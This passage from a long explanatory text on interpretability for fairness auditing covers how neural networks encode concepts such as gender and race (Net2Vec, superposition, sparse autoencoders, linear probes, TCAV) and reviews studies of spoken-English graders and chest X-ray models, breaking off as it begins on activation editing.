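Here A(k, x) is the activation of filter k at one position in image x, and T(k) is a threshold that the filter's activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions across all images. The bracket equals 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights w(k) are fitted to labelled images, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted region if that number exceeds one half. For classification, the weights were fitted to each filter's average activation over the whole image.

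The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination matched or beat the best single filter on new images.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because choosing a single filter is the same as setting all the other weights to zero. A perfectly fitted combination can therefore never do worse than a single filter on the images used for fitting. A combination can do worse only if the fitting fails or the weights do not carry over to new images. The size of the improvement is better evidence. Overlap with the marked regions was two to four times as high for combinations as for single filters in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels.

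Most concepts needed only some of the filters in the last convolutional layer. Classification stopped improving at about 50 filters for most categories, and scenes came close to their best result with 15. Segmentation peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, more filters made the results worse, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to less stable training when there are more weights to fit.

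The combinations failed mostly where data were scarce. In classification, 133 concepts did worse with the combination in the last layer, and 103 of them had at most 20 positive training examples. In segmentation, the failures were mostly concepts with 10 to 100 training examples or objects that covered less than 1% of the image. A fairness analyst may have this problem with a small minority group, because weights fitted to 20 photographs could reflect their peculiarities.

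Fong and Vedaldi also found that many filters respond to several concepts. One filter in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were each the best single filter for segmenting at least 20 concepts. Related concepts had similar weights. The cosine similarity between the weights for "dog" and "cat" was 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

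A successful combination can still consist of neurons that are each specific to one thing. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model has separate neurons for baseball players, basketball players and other kinds of athlete, so no single neuron identifies athletes in general, but a sum of them does. The result would look the same if each neuron responded to a mixture of unrelated things. For athletes, an analyst can distinguish the two cases by checking which neurons are active together, since a baseball player should activate only the baseball neuron. That check does not work for a concept like "living female soccer player", because the neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" should all be active at once.

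### Gender in a face-identification network

Net2Vec did not test gender or race, but Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for gender in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*. Their network had learned to distinguish 58,020 people using 5.7 million photographs, without gender labels. They ran it on about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people and recorded the activations of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer.

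The activations of 71.5% of the neurons differed significantly between women and men. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the test treated several photographs of the same person as independent. On average, gender accounted for only 0.45% of the variance in a neuron's activation, compared with 69.1% for the person's identity. If activations are roughly normally distributed, 0.45% corresponds to a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations and an AUC of about 0.54. For the neuron most closely related to gender, the share was 4.1% and the AUC would be about 0.62, slightly below the AUC of each neuron in the sixteen-neuron example.

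A linear classifier that used all 512 neurons nevertheless identified gender correctly in 91.1% of photographs. Parde and colleagues always tested it on people who were not in its training data. Guessing "male" every time would have been right in 57% of cases. The result is close to what the arithmetic of weak cues predicts. With independent neurons, the best weighted sum would separate women from men by about

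√(512 × 0.018) ≈ 3 standard deviations

where 0.018 is the square of the average neuron's gap. That would give about 94% correct. The neurons were in fact nearly independent, with 95% of the correlations between pairs below 0.17 in size.

Here no neuron added up the cues for gender, although the architecture allowed it. The network was trained to tell individuals apart, and gender is only one of many differences that help with that. The result therefore supports looking for gender in combinations of neurons when a network has learned it as a by-product of another task, as a hiring or medical model might. However, the result comes from one layer of one network and does not show that such models always spread gender across neurons.

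### Concepts in overlapping directions

The argument from superposition explains why individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. Superposition means that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and allowing the directions to overlap. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of available directions grows exponentially with n if small overlaps are acceptable.

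The smallest interesting case has three concepts, here "wheel", "snow" and "guitar", and two neurons, which can take negative values. Each concept has a direction of length 1, at 120° to the other two. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the concept's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for wheel | Reading for snow | Reading for guitar |
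|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guitar | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and snow | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to two of them. Neuron 1 alone cannot distinguish snow from a guitar, because both set it to −0.5. The next layer can still recover each concept perfectly when it occurs alone. When two concepts occur together, their recovered values fall to half strength, and when all three do, the activations cancel out and none can be recovered. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that storing a concept this way helps a network only to the extent that later steps can recover its value despite the interference.

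Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces arrangements like this one. Their small networks compress a list of concept values x into a shorter vector h and then try to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, b is a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important concepts. Without ReLU, the network stores only as many concepts as h has dimensions.

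How many it stores with the ReLU step depends on how often the concepts occur. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five concepts of different importance and two dimensions. When all the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions form the triangle of the example, in which each takes up two thirds of a dimension:

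D = 1 / (1 + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 2/3

Rarity matters because concepts interfere only when they occur together. If "wheel", "snow" and "guitar" each appear independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of images, compared with 50% if each appears in half of them. Superposition is therefore a doubtful explanation for gender, which is relevant to nearly every input about a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a concept that occurred more often than the others pushed the others' directions away from its own and took up more space.

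These results also suggest how a network might store gender. A network tends to represent concepts that never occur together in opposite directions, because negative overlap is easy to remove. If it treats "male" and "female" as mutually exclusive, it could place them at opposite ends of one dimension.

A dimension reserved for gender need not be a neuron, however. A network's design encourages concepts to line up with neurons only where it applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately. The internal state that a language model passes from layer to layer has no such step, so there is no reason to expect "female" to coincide with a coordinate. Analysts have to look for directions there even if there is no superposition.

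### Superposition in real language models

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in language models using 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons distinguished one of these phrases almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words. But in a wider range of texts, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A researcher who checked only its strongest responses would have missed this, because 16 of the top 20 were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

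The combinations were much more specific than the individual neurons. The sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the team observed, although each neuron sometimes responded more strongly to something else. Word pairs are a nearly ideal case for superposition because there are very many of them and only one can end at any given position in a text, whereas gender has neither property. Gurnee and colleagues found the signs of superposition mainly in the first quarter of the layers and the seemingly dedicated neurons mostly in the middle layers.

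More recent sources disagree on whether superposition in large language models is established. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that these models show strong superposition. In its toy model, the prediction error caused by overlapping directions falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and the language models match this relationship quantitatively. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

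Gender neurons that also handle grammar or other protected attributes are consistent with superposition but do not prove it, because mixed neurons can arise without a shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which they appeared as a side effect of noise or of training that favours few active neurons. The cause matters less to a fairness analyst than the fact that a mixed neuron's activation is ambiguous until one looks at the neurons around it.

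### Recovering directions with sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec needs labelled examples of each concept. If a network really does represent each input as a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover the whole set without labels. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, attempts this. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

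z = g(Wᵀx + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is a layer's activation vector, z contains the strength of each latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of D are the directions of the latents, and b and c are constants. The function g sets most entries of z to zero, in one common version by keeping only the k largest. Training minimises the reconstruction error ½‖x − x̂‖², and some versions add a penalty on active latents. There are usually several times as many latents as neurons.

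For the two neurons in the example, an autoencoder with three latents could learn the directions for "wheel", "snow" and "guitar". Given the activations for snow, (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5, then sets the negative numbers to zero. Only the "snow" latent remains active, and the decoder multiplies its direction by 1 to restore the original activations. If wheel and snow occur together, the same interference that affected the next layer of the network also affects the encoder.

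*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the technique to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and traces much of the interest in the technique to the toy models of superposition. Many of the directions found this way are considerably easier to interpret than neurons, so an analyst might hope for one latent that stands only for "female".

That hope applies the claim about single neurons to latents. A latent is a weighted combination of neurons, so a network can have a gender latent without having a gender neuron. As with a neuron, the analyst still needs evidence of what the latent detects and how it affects the output. She also chooses the number of latents in the autoencoder and the rule for which ones stay active, so the latents she finds depend partly on those choices.

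Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, then trained an autoencoder for each of its eight layers. They used 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", to check which of eleven concepts each autoencoder latent matched best. Of the 523 latents that met their criteria, 74 best matched "male", an average of about nine per layer. These latents do not seem to detect the concept cleanly, since their mean average precision, a score of how well a latent ranks prompts with the concept above the others, was 0.309, where 1 is perfect.

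The result is weaker evidence against single latents than it seems. Mahran and Simbeck excluded every latent that was active for more than 150 prompts, which could have removed a very general latent. Their model was also small, and its longer passages lost coherence.

Part of the fragmentation may come from the autoencoder. Zhu and colleagues point out that the usual autoencoders do not allow negative latents. If a model represents gender as one direction, positive for men and negative for women, such an autoencoder must use two latents or fail to capture one gender. Zhu and colleagues' version keeps the entries of z with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative. In sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Two latents for gender in an ordinary autoencoder therefore do not prove that the model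 has two separate representations.

Negative values create another ambiguity. In the example with two neurons, the activations for wheel and snow together, (0.5, 0.87), are the negative of those for a guitar. An autoencoder that allows negative values and prefers few active latents could therefore represent an image of a wheel and snow as "minus one guitar".

Zhu and colleagues tested their version on four language models and seven tasks. It matched or beat the difference in means, a simple supervised method that subtracts the average activations for one set of labelled examples from those for another. Earlier studies had found the difference in means better than sparse autoencoders at steering. An autoencoder has no clear advantage for gender or race, which analysts already know to look for and can often obtain labels for. It is more useful for finding associations that nobody thought to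 label.

### Concepts that do not fit a single direction

All of these methods assign a concept one direction, and projecting people's activations onto that direction places everyone on a single line. That may suit age, or gender where a network distinguishes only women and men, but it suits race less well. Suppose a network represents three racial groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Projecting them onto any line puts two groups at the same point or one group between the other two, although no group is intermediate in the network's representation. Separating all three equally well requires two directions.

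A concept that occupies several directions is different from one that is spread over many neurons. When Parde and colleagues ranked the directions in their face network by how much the activations varied along them, information about gender was concentrated in two ranges, roughly the 2nd to 10th directions and the 164th to 202nd, although a single weighted sum could still combine both ranges.

A concept can also form several clusters or overlap with other concepts. Mikriukov and colleagues found such distributions in six image networks by computing a separate concept vector for each image. They recommend describing a concept with a mixture of several Gaussian distributions instead of one vector. Auditors usually want to know whether changing the concept changes the decision. A mixture answers this less directly because it doesn't provide a single direction in which to change the concept.

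Some combinations of cues cannot work as a weighted sum at all. Jean is usually a man's name in French and a woman's in English, while Laurence is usually a woman's name in French and a man's in English. Imagine a layer with one neuron for the name (1 for Jean, 0 for Laurence) and one for the language (1 for French, 0 for English). For any choice of weights,

score(Jean, French) + score(Laurence, English) = score(Jean, English) + score(Laurence, French)

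The two men are on the left and the two women on the right. If a direction in this layer scored both women above a cut-off and both men below it, the two sums could not be equal, so no direction separates the women from the men. Gender can still be inferred from the layer, but only with a non-linear step. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that Net2Vec would miss such concepts because it is linear.

There are reasons to expect networks to make important concepts linear eventually. Each neuron begins by computing a weighted sum, so the next layer can use a concept directly if it lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that other formats are generally inefficient because decoding them would take additional layers. A later neuron could combine name and language, for example, and gender would then have a direction from that layer on.

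When no direction fits, the analyst may also have chosen the wrong concept. Gurnee and colleagues describe a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who tried to read from its activations whether each square held a black or a white piece succeeded only with non-linear classifiers. A later study found that linear classifiers worked when trained to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had represented the board along directions, but not in the categories the researchers first tried. A network analysed for fairness may likewise use categories that differ from those on an equal-opportunities form.

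## Finding a protected concept and testing whether the model uses it

If a network represents gender along a direction in its activations, an analyst who suspects discrimination has to find that direction and then test whether moving along it changes the output. Du and colleagues recommend these two steps for bias that no input feature explains. The first step shows that the network encodes gender, meaning that someone can read it from the activations, and the second shows whether the network uses it.

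A concept can be easy to read from a layer without affecting the output, or hard to read and still affect it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the output is twice the activation of neuron 1. Neuron 2 is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. An analyst can read gender from neuron 2 without error, but this signal has no effect because the output does not depend on neuron 2. Suppose instead that the output equals the activation of neuron 2, and that women's average activation there is only 0.2 standard deviations higher than men's. The best cut-off classifies just 54% of people correctly, yet any change in neuron 2 changes the output by the same amount. How well an analyst can read a concept depends on how far apart the groups' activations are, while the concept's influence depends on what later layers do with those activations.

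### Finding the direction

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as its input:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w contains one weight per neuron, b is a constant and σ turns the sum into a probability. The analyst collects examples with and without the concept, records the network's activations on them, and fits w and b without changing the network. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well the layer encodes the concept.

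*TCAV* (Been Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) bases its explanations on the probe's weights. Its concept activation vector (CAV) is the weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between examples and counterexamples. To define "striped", an analyst needs only some photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. The team used 30 to 500 pictures per concept, and the concept did not have to be one of the network's training labels.

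The difference in means, a simpler way to find a direction, does not always point the same way as the CAV. Suppose neuron 1 averages one unit higher for women than for men, and neuron 2 averages the same for both. Within each gender, both neurons follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the weights of the best linear classifier are proportional to

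Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) ∝ (1, −0.8)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. The classifier subtracts neuron 2 because this cancels much of the noise in neuron 1.

If the output equals neuron 2, a step along the difference of means leaves it unchanged, but a step of length 1 along the CAV lowers it by 0.62. An analyst with only the CAV would report that the concept "female" lowers the output, although women and men do not differ on average in neuron 2, the only neuron that affects it. A direction that separates two groups well does not always describe well how they differ, so it is worth computing both the CAV and the difference of means.

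### Measuring influence with TCAV

TCAV stands for testing with concept activation vectors. In the revised version of 2018, the test starts from the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the layer's activation vector for input x, f is the output as a function of those activations, ∇f is its gradient, and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. S(x) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the gradient and the CAV.

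Suppose a network scores job applicants from their photographs, and the CAV for "female" in a layer of two neurons is (0.6, 0.8).

| Applicant | Gradient | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 | −0.4 |

The TCAV score is the share of inputs with a positive derivative, here 3/5 = 0.6. A small move towards "female" would raise the output for three of the applicants and lower it for the other two.

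The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the derivatives. If the last gradient were (−20, 10), its derivative would be −4 and the score would still be 0.6, but the average derivative would fall from 0.19 to −0.53. Dividing all the gradients by a thousand would not change the score either. A score of 1 means that a concept always shifts the output in the same direction, but the effect may be too weak to change any decision. Reporting the average and spread of the derivatives with the score would reveal such weak effects.

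The 2017 version took a full step instead of an infinitesimal one, adding the CAV to each image's activations, running the remaining layers and counting how often the class probability rose. Been Kim and colleagues called this somewhat ad hoc because the step's length depends on how the probe is trained. The derivative avoids that problem but can miss a concept whose effect has levelled off, like the income that stops adding points above a certain amount.

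### Repeated training and relative CAVs

Meaningless directions can also have high TCAV scores. When the team trained CAVs to separate one random set of photographs from another, the resulting directions often scored fairly high for the class "zebra", as did the direction for a lace-like texture. This happens when the gradients for all zebra photographs point roughly the same way. Almost any direction then has derivatives of the same sign for nearly all the photographs, so its score is close to 0 or 1.

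The remedy is to train the CAV repeatedly, each time against a new set of random counterexamples. The 2018 version typically uses 500 runs and a t-test of whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. A meaningless direction should fall on either side of 0.5 about equally often, whereas a meaningful one should stay on one side.

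With so many runs, small departures from 0.5 become statistically significant. A mean of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives t = 2.2, which is significant at the usual 5% level. All the runs also share the same concept photographs, so the test cannot detect a poor choice of photographs. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, advises correcting for the number of concepts tested and checking that the scores meet the assumptions of the t-test, such as normality. Scores clustered near 0 or 1 are far from normally distributed.

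A relative CAV separates one concept from another rather than from random images. A probe trained on photographs of women against random photographs of cars, landscapes and furniture may learn a direction for "person". Training it on women against men removes what the two sets have in common. A positive derivative then means that moving from "male" towards "female" raises the output. For race, the direction also depends on which group the analyst picks for comparison.

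### Aprons, ping-pong balls and captions

Been Kim and colleagues applied the 2018 version to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers whose training data had no labels for gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", more strongly in layers closer to the output. The ping-pong ball result quantified an association that Stock and Cisse had described qualitatively in 2017.

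These results show that a network can use gender and race to recognize classes that are not defined by either, probably because the training photographs show certain people with certain objects. The results do not concern decisions about people. In the 2017 version, the concept "red" similarly mattered for cucumbers, probably because many cucumber photographs include tomatoes, and "baby" mattered for school buses because some school bus photographs show children.

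For most networks, nobody knows which concepts matter, so the team built a case where they could find out. They added captions naming the class to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained several networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to rely on the image or the caption. The team then tested the networks on photographs without captions, and those that had relied on captions lost accuracy. The TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts closely matched these results.

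The team then showed 50 people saliency maps, a kind of attribution map, and asked whether the image or the caption had been more important. They chose correctly 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident even when wrong. Achtibat and colleagues later found a similar result with integrated gradients and black borders. The participants did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment shows a weakness of saliency maps but does not show that people understand TCAV better. The two concepts were also easy to tell apart, unlike gender and the many things correlated with it.

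Been Kim's *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, the slides for a 2018 conference talk, also describes a test of TCAV against medical knowledge, using a network that graded an eye disease caused by diabetes. For the most severe grade, which the network predicted accurately, the concepts with high TCAV scores were those doctors use. For the mildest grade, which it often confused with the next one, the scores did not match doctors' criteria. TCAV thus helped locate an error without anyone having to know in advance what the network had learned.

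### The doctor classifier

The best-known example of TCAV in fairness analysis involves a network that recognises doctors. Du and colleagues write that TCAV found a gender concept in the network and that the concept "not woman" would greatly raise its confidence that a picture shows a doctor. They present this as a finding but cite no experiment.

The doctor example seems to have begun as an illustration. The introduction to the 2017 version of *TCAV* uses a doctor class to explain why input features cannot reveal gender bias, and suggests testing whether gender matters more than wearing scrubs. The paper also sorts photographs of doctors by their similarity to a "lab coat" direction, but reports no gender test for the class. Kim's slides show "doctor-ness" and a chart comparing "women" with "not women" under the goal of the method, and do not list them among the results. Google's *At I/O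 '19* (2019) treats the case as hypothetical, saying only that TCAV "could reveal" such a bias. The documented findings on gender and race concern aprons and ping-pong balls.

### Gender and first language in speaking tests

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) tests separately whether two networks that grade spoken English encode a protected concept and whether they use it. The candidates took a business English test in which they answered short questions about themselves, and human examiners scored them from 0 to 6. One network, based on the language model BERT, receives only a transcript, while the other, based on the speech model Whisper, also receives the recording.

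For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe and reported its balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing however rare the concept is. To measure influence they used the average over candidates of

B = 1 − cos(v, ∇f)

where the second term is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient of the grade. A value of 1 means that the two are at right angles, so the concept has no influence. Below 1, more of the concept raises the grade, and above 1 it lowers it. The table shows the 2,048 numbers that enter Whisper's final layers and BERT's last hidden layer, which has 20 neurons. The gap is the difference in average human score between candidates with and without the attribute.

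| Concept | Whisper: accuracy | Whisper: B | BERT: accuracy | BERT: B | Gap in human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 85.0% | 1.02 | 51.8% | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| First language Dutch | 88.5% | 0.96 | 65.6% | 0.52 | +0.82 |
| First language Gujarati | 88.9% | 1.00 | 66.4% | 1.10 | −0.45 |
| At least elementary level (A2) | 91.8% | 0.83 | 87.4% | 0.46 | +2.51 |

Gender was easy to read from Whisper's activations, presumably from features of the voice such as pitch, but the gender direction was almost at right angles to the direction that raises the grade. In a second collection of recordings, where another program had inferred the speakers' gender, B was again 1.02. In BERT, by contrast, the probe for Dutch was right only about two thirds of the time, yet its direction was well aligned with higher grades.

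This alignment is not yet evidence of bias in favour of Dutch speakers, because they also scored 0.82 points higher with human examiners. BERT's last hidden layer is used to produce a grade, so it probably contains little information besides proficiency. A probe for Dutch speakers can then identify them only by their proficiency, so the direction it finds is close to the direction for proficiency. Comparing Dutch speakers with other candidates who had the same human score would help to separate bias from proficiency.

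The 85% accuracy for gender in Whisper is probably too high, because Labroo and colleagues measured it on the same candidates they used to train the probes. They had gender data for 1,256 candidates, fewer than the 2,048 activations, and a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually fit even random labels, though a penalty on large weights limits this. A direction that partly fits noise will also tend to lie at right angles to the gradient, which pushes B towards 1. However, the proficiency direction reached 0.83 in the same layer, so the measure could detect influence there.

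Comparing B between layers of different sizes is also risky. The cosine between two random directions in a layer of d neurons is typically about 1/√d, or 0.22 for BERT's 20 neurons and 0.02 for Whisper's 2,048. The Dutch cosines, 0.48 in BERT and 0.04 in Whisper, are both about twice the size expected by chance, so the difference between the B values of 0.52 and 0.96 overstates how differently the two graders treat the concept. BERT's B of 1.11 for gender is well within the range of chance, and the probe used to calculate it barely beat guessing.

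The researchers repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoders, training the probes on the latents and translating the resulting directions back into neurons. Every concept became readable to some degree, including several first languages for which the ordinary probes had predicted the same label for everyone. However, the measured influence shrank. B for Dutch rose from 0.52 to 0.92 in BERT's last hidden layer, but stayed at 0.96 in Whisper's large layer.

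The results for proficiency give reason to doubt that the autoencoder had separated being Dutch from speaking well, and therefore that 0.92 is the better estimate. For proficiency, B moved from 0.46 to 0.67, even though the grade should depend on proficiency. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder loses part of the signal because it is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, not to preserve whatever determines the grade. They suggest training one that gives more weight to errors that affect the score.

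### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues, who showed that networks can identify race from medical images, also tested whether networks trained only to detect disease had learned information about race. They used a linear probe on the second-to-last layer, keeping the rest of the network fixed and training a new final layer to predict race. The probe succeeded even where race and disease were poorly correlated, and they concluded that medical networks risk relying on race in their decisions.

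Glocker and colleagues applied the same test to networks that could not have learned about race in this way. One had been trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, never on X-rays. Another had random weights and no training. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

| Fixed network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
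| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs did as well as the disease networks, which suggests that X-rays contain information about race and that many ways of processing an image preserve it. Success with the probe therefore does not show that training on disease taught a network about race. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. A failed probe would be evidence that a network does not use race, at least linearly, but a successful one is much weaker evidence that it does.

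To test whether the disease network used race or sex, they examined the directions along which its activations varied most. The main direction separated sick from healthy patients, with no visible pattern by race or sex. They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. This network encoded race much more strongly, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe's, but was no better at detecting disease. Sex, disease and race mostly varied along different directions in its activations, though the method always makes these directions perpendicular.

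The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a visual check can miss weak associations. Some of their statistical tests found differences between racial groups in the network's outputs. In one of two datasets, the networks also remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, even after the team balanced the test data by race, age and frequency of disease.

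In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual check with a measurement. They used 230,697 chest X-rays, 24 patient attributes, ten findings such as an enlarged heart, and six networks with fixed weights. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that attribute. Then they retrained the final classifier and recorded how far its AUC for each finding fell.

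| Attribute | AUC for reading the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode from the networks than sex or race, but removing it damaged performance more than ten times as much. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding among the patients was the best predictor of this damage, accounting for about half of the variation. The ranking of attributes was almost the same in all six networks.

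However, the fall in AUC measures something different from a directional derivative. Yeonsu Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could make up for the loss with other information. A fall near zero therefore shows that the classifier does not need race, but the original classifier may still have used it. Because AUC measures accuracy, the fall can also miss an objectionable use of race. If a classifier lowered Black patients' scores for no medical reason, removing race might leave its AUC unchanged or even raise it.

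The removal was also only linear. Afterwards, a small non-linear network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so the team limits its claim to linear use. When they tried non-linear removal on five of the attributes, removing sex and race again had the least effect.

They also compared accuracy between racial groups. The AUC for a finding differed by 0.069 on average between the best-served and worst-served of four groups, many times the effect of removing race. In the six networks where they tested removal, the gap went from 0.071 to 0.070, so the unequal accuracy did not come from a removable race direction. Part of the gap may be noise, since small groups tend to widen it, and the groups' average AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

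Other researchers link encoding more closely to unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found information about age, race and sex in networks for chest X-rays, eye scans and skin images, and argues that encoding this information leads to fairness gaps. An association across networks cannot show that encoding causes the gaps, because a network may encode race strongly and be unfair for unrelated reasons. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) comes closer to an experiment by varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checking whether measures of fairness change with it.

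Automated detectors can produce false positives here too. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) combines 13 methods for finding such shortcuts in the activations of medical networks. Three of them detected a shortcut every time in data that contained none. The toolkit therefore relies on agreement between methods, which helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

### The choice of examples

A concept means whatever its examples have in common that the counterexamples lack. Du and colleagues suggest defining a racial concept with a set of photographs of people with darker skin, but a probe trained on these may learn skin tone or lighting rather than race. In the 2017 version of *TCAV*, a concept built from pictures of female fashion models was important for the class "bikini". If the analyst had labelled those pictures "women", the result would have seemed to be about gender, though slimness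 or posing for a camera could explain it equally well.

Been Kim and colleagues recommend sorting new images by how closely their activations align with the CAV and checking the images at both extremes. When they sorted photographs of corgis by the "striped" CAV, the top images had a striped tube or vertical blinds in the background, so the CAV did respond to stripes. This check only works for concepts that people can see, so it would not help with race in chest X-rays, where radiologists cannot tell whether the sorting is right.

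### Correlated concepts

Even well-chosen examples of a concept have other properties too. Suppose that in the hiring network neuron 1 responds to gender and neuron 2 to long hair, and that the difference of means between the photographs of women and men is (0.6, 0.8), the direction in the worked example. Applicant 4, whose gradient is (0, 1), has the largest derivative for "female" even though her score depends only on hair.

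If the analyst instead uses women and men with hair of the same length, the direction becomes (1, 0). The derivatives are then 1, −1, 0.5, 0 and −2, so the concept raises two scores, lowers two and leaves one unchanged. The TCAV score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, although the network and the applicants are the same. Matching removes only the correlations that the analyst thinks of. Probing also cannot determine whether hair should count as part of gender, which is a question about discrimination.

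In medicine, a network may be able to predict a protected attribute only through properties correlated with it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other hospitals, and the experiments suggest that these predictions relied on known differences between the patient groups. A "race" direction in such a network might largely represent those differences.

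### The choice of layer

Both readability and influence change from layer to layer. In the image classifier of the 2017 study, probes could read colours in every layer, but could reliably read objects and people only in later ones. In the Whisper grader, the accuracy for gender dropped from 85.0% to 61.8% between two neighbouring layers. In BERT, B for Dutch dropped from 0.91 in one hidden layer to 0.52 in the next. An analyst who tests only one layer could report that a concept is absent, present but unused, or influential, depending on the layer.

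Been Kim and colleagues suggest the last layer as the default for someone interested only in the final prediction. But if the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, its gradient is the same for every input, and so is the directional derivative. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, however weak the concept's influence. Only the size of the derivative shows how much a concept matters in that layer, and the TCAV score leaves it out.

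## Editing protected concepts inside the model

TCAV estimates how the output would respond to a tiny change in the activations along a concept's direction. An analyst can also make a larger change along that direction while the network runs and compare the new output with the original. This tests the edit's causal effect, because the input and weights stay the same. If the edit removes a difference between groups without harming the network's performance, a developer can keep it in place as a remedy.

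### Steering, ablation and affine editing

Let h be a layer's activation vector and u a direction of length 1. The product h·u, called the projection, measures how far the activation lies along u. The three common edits are

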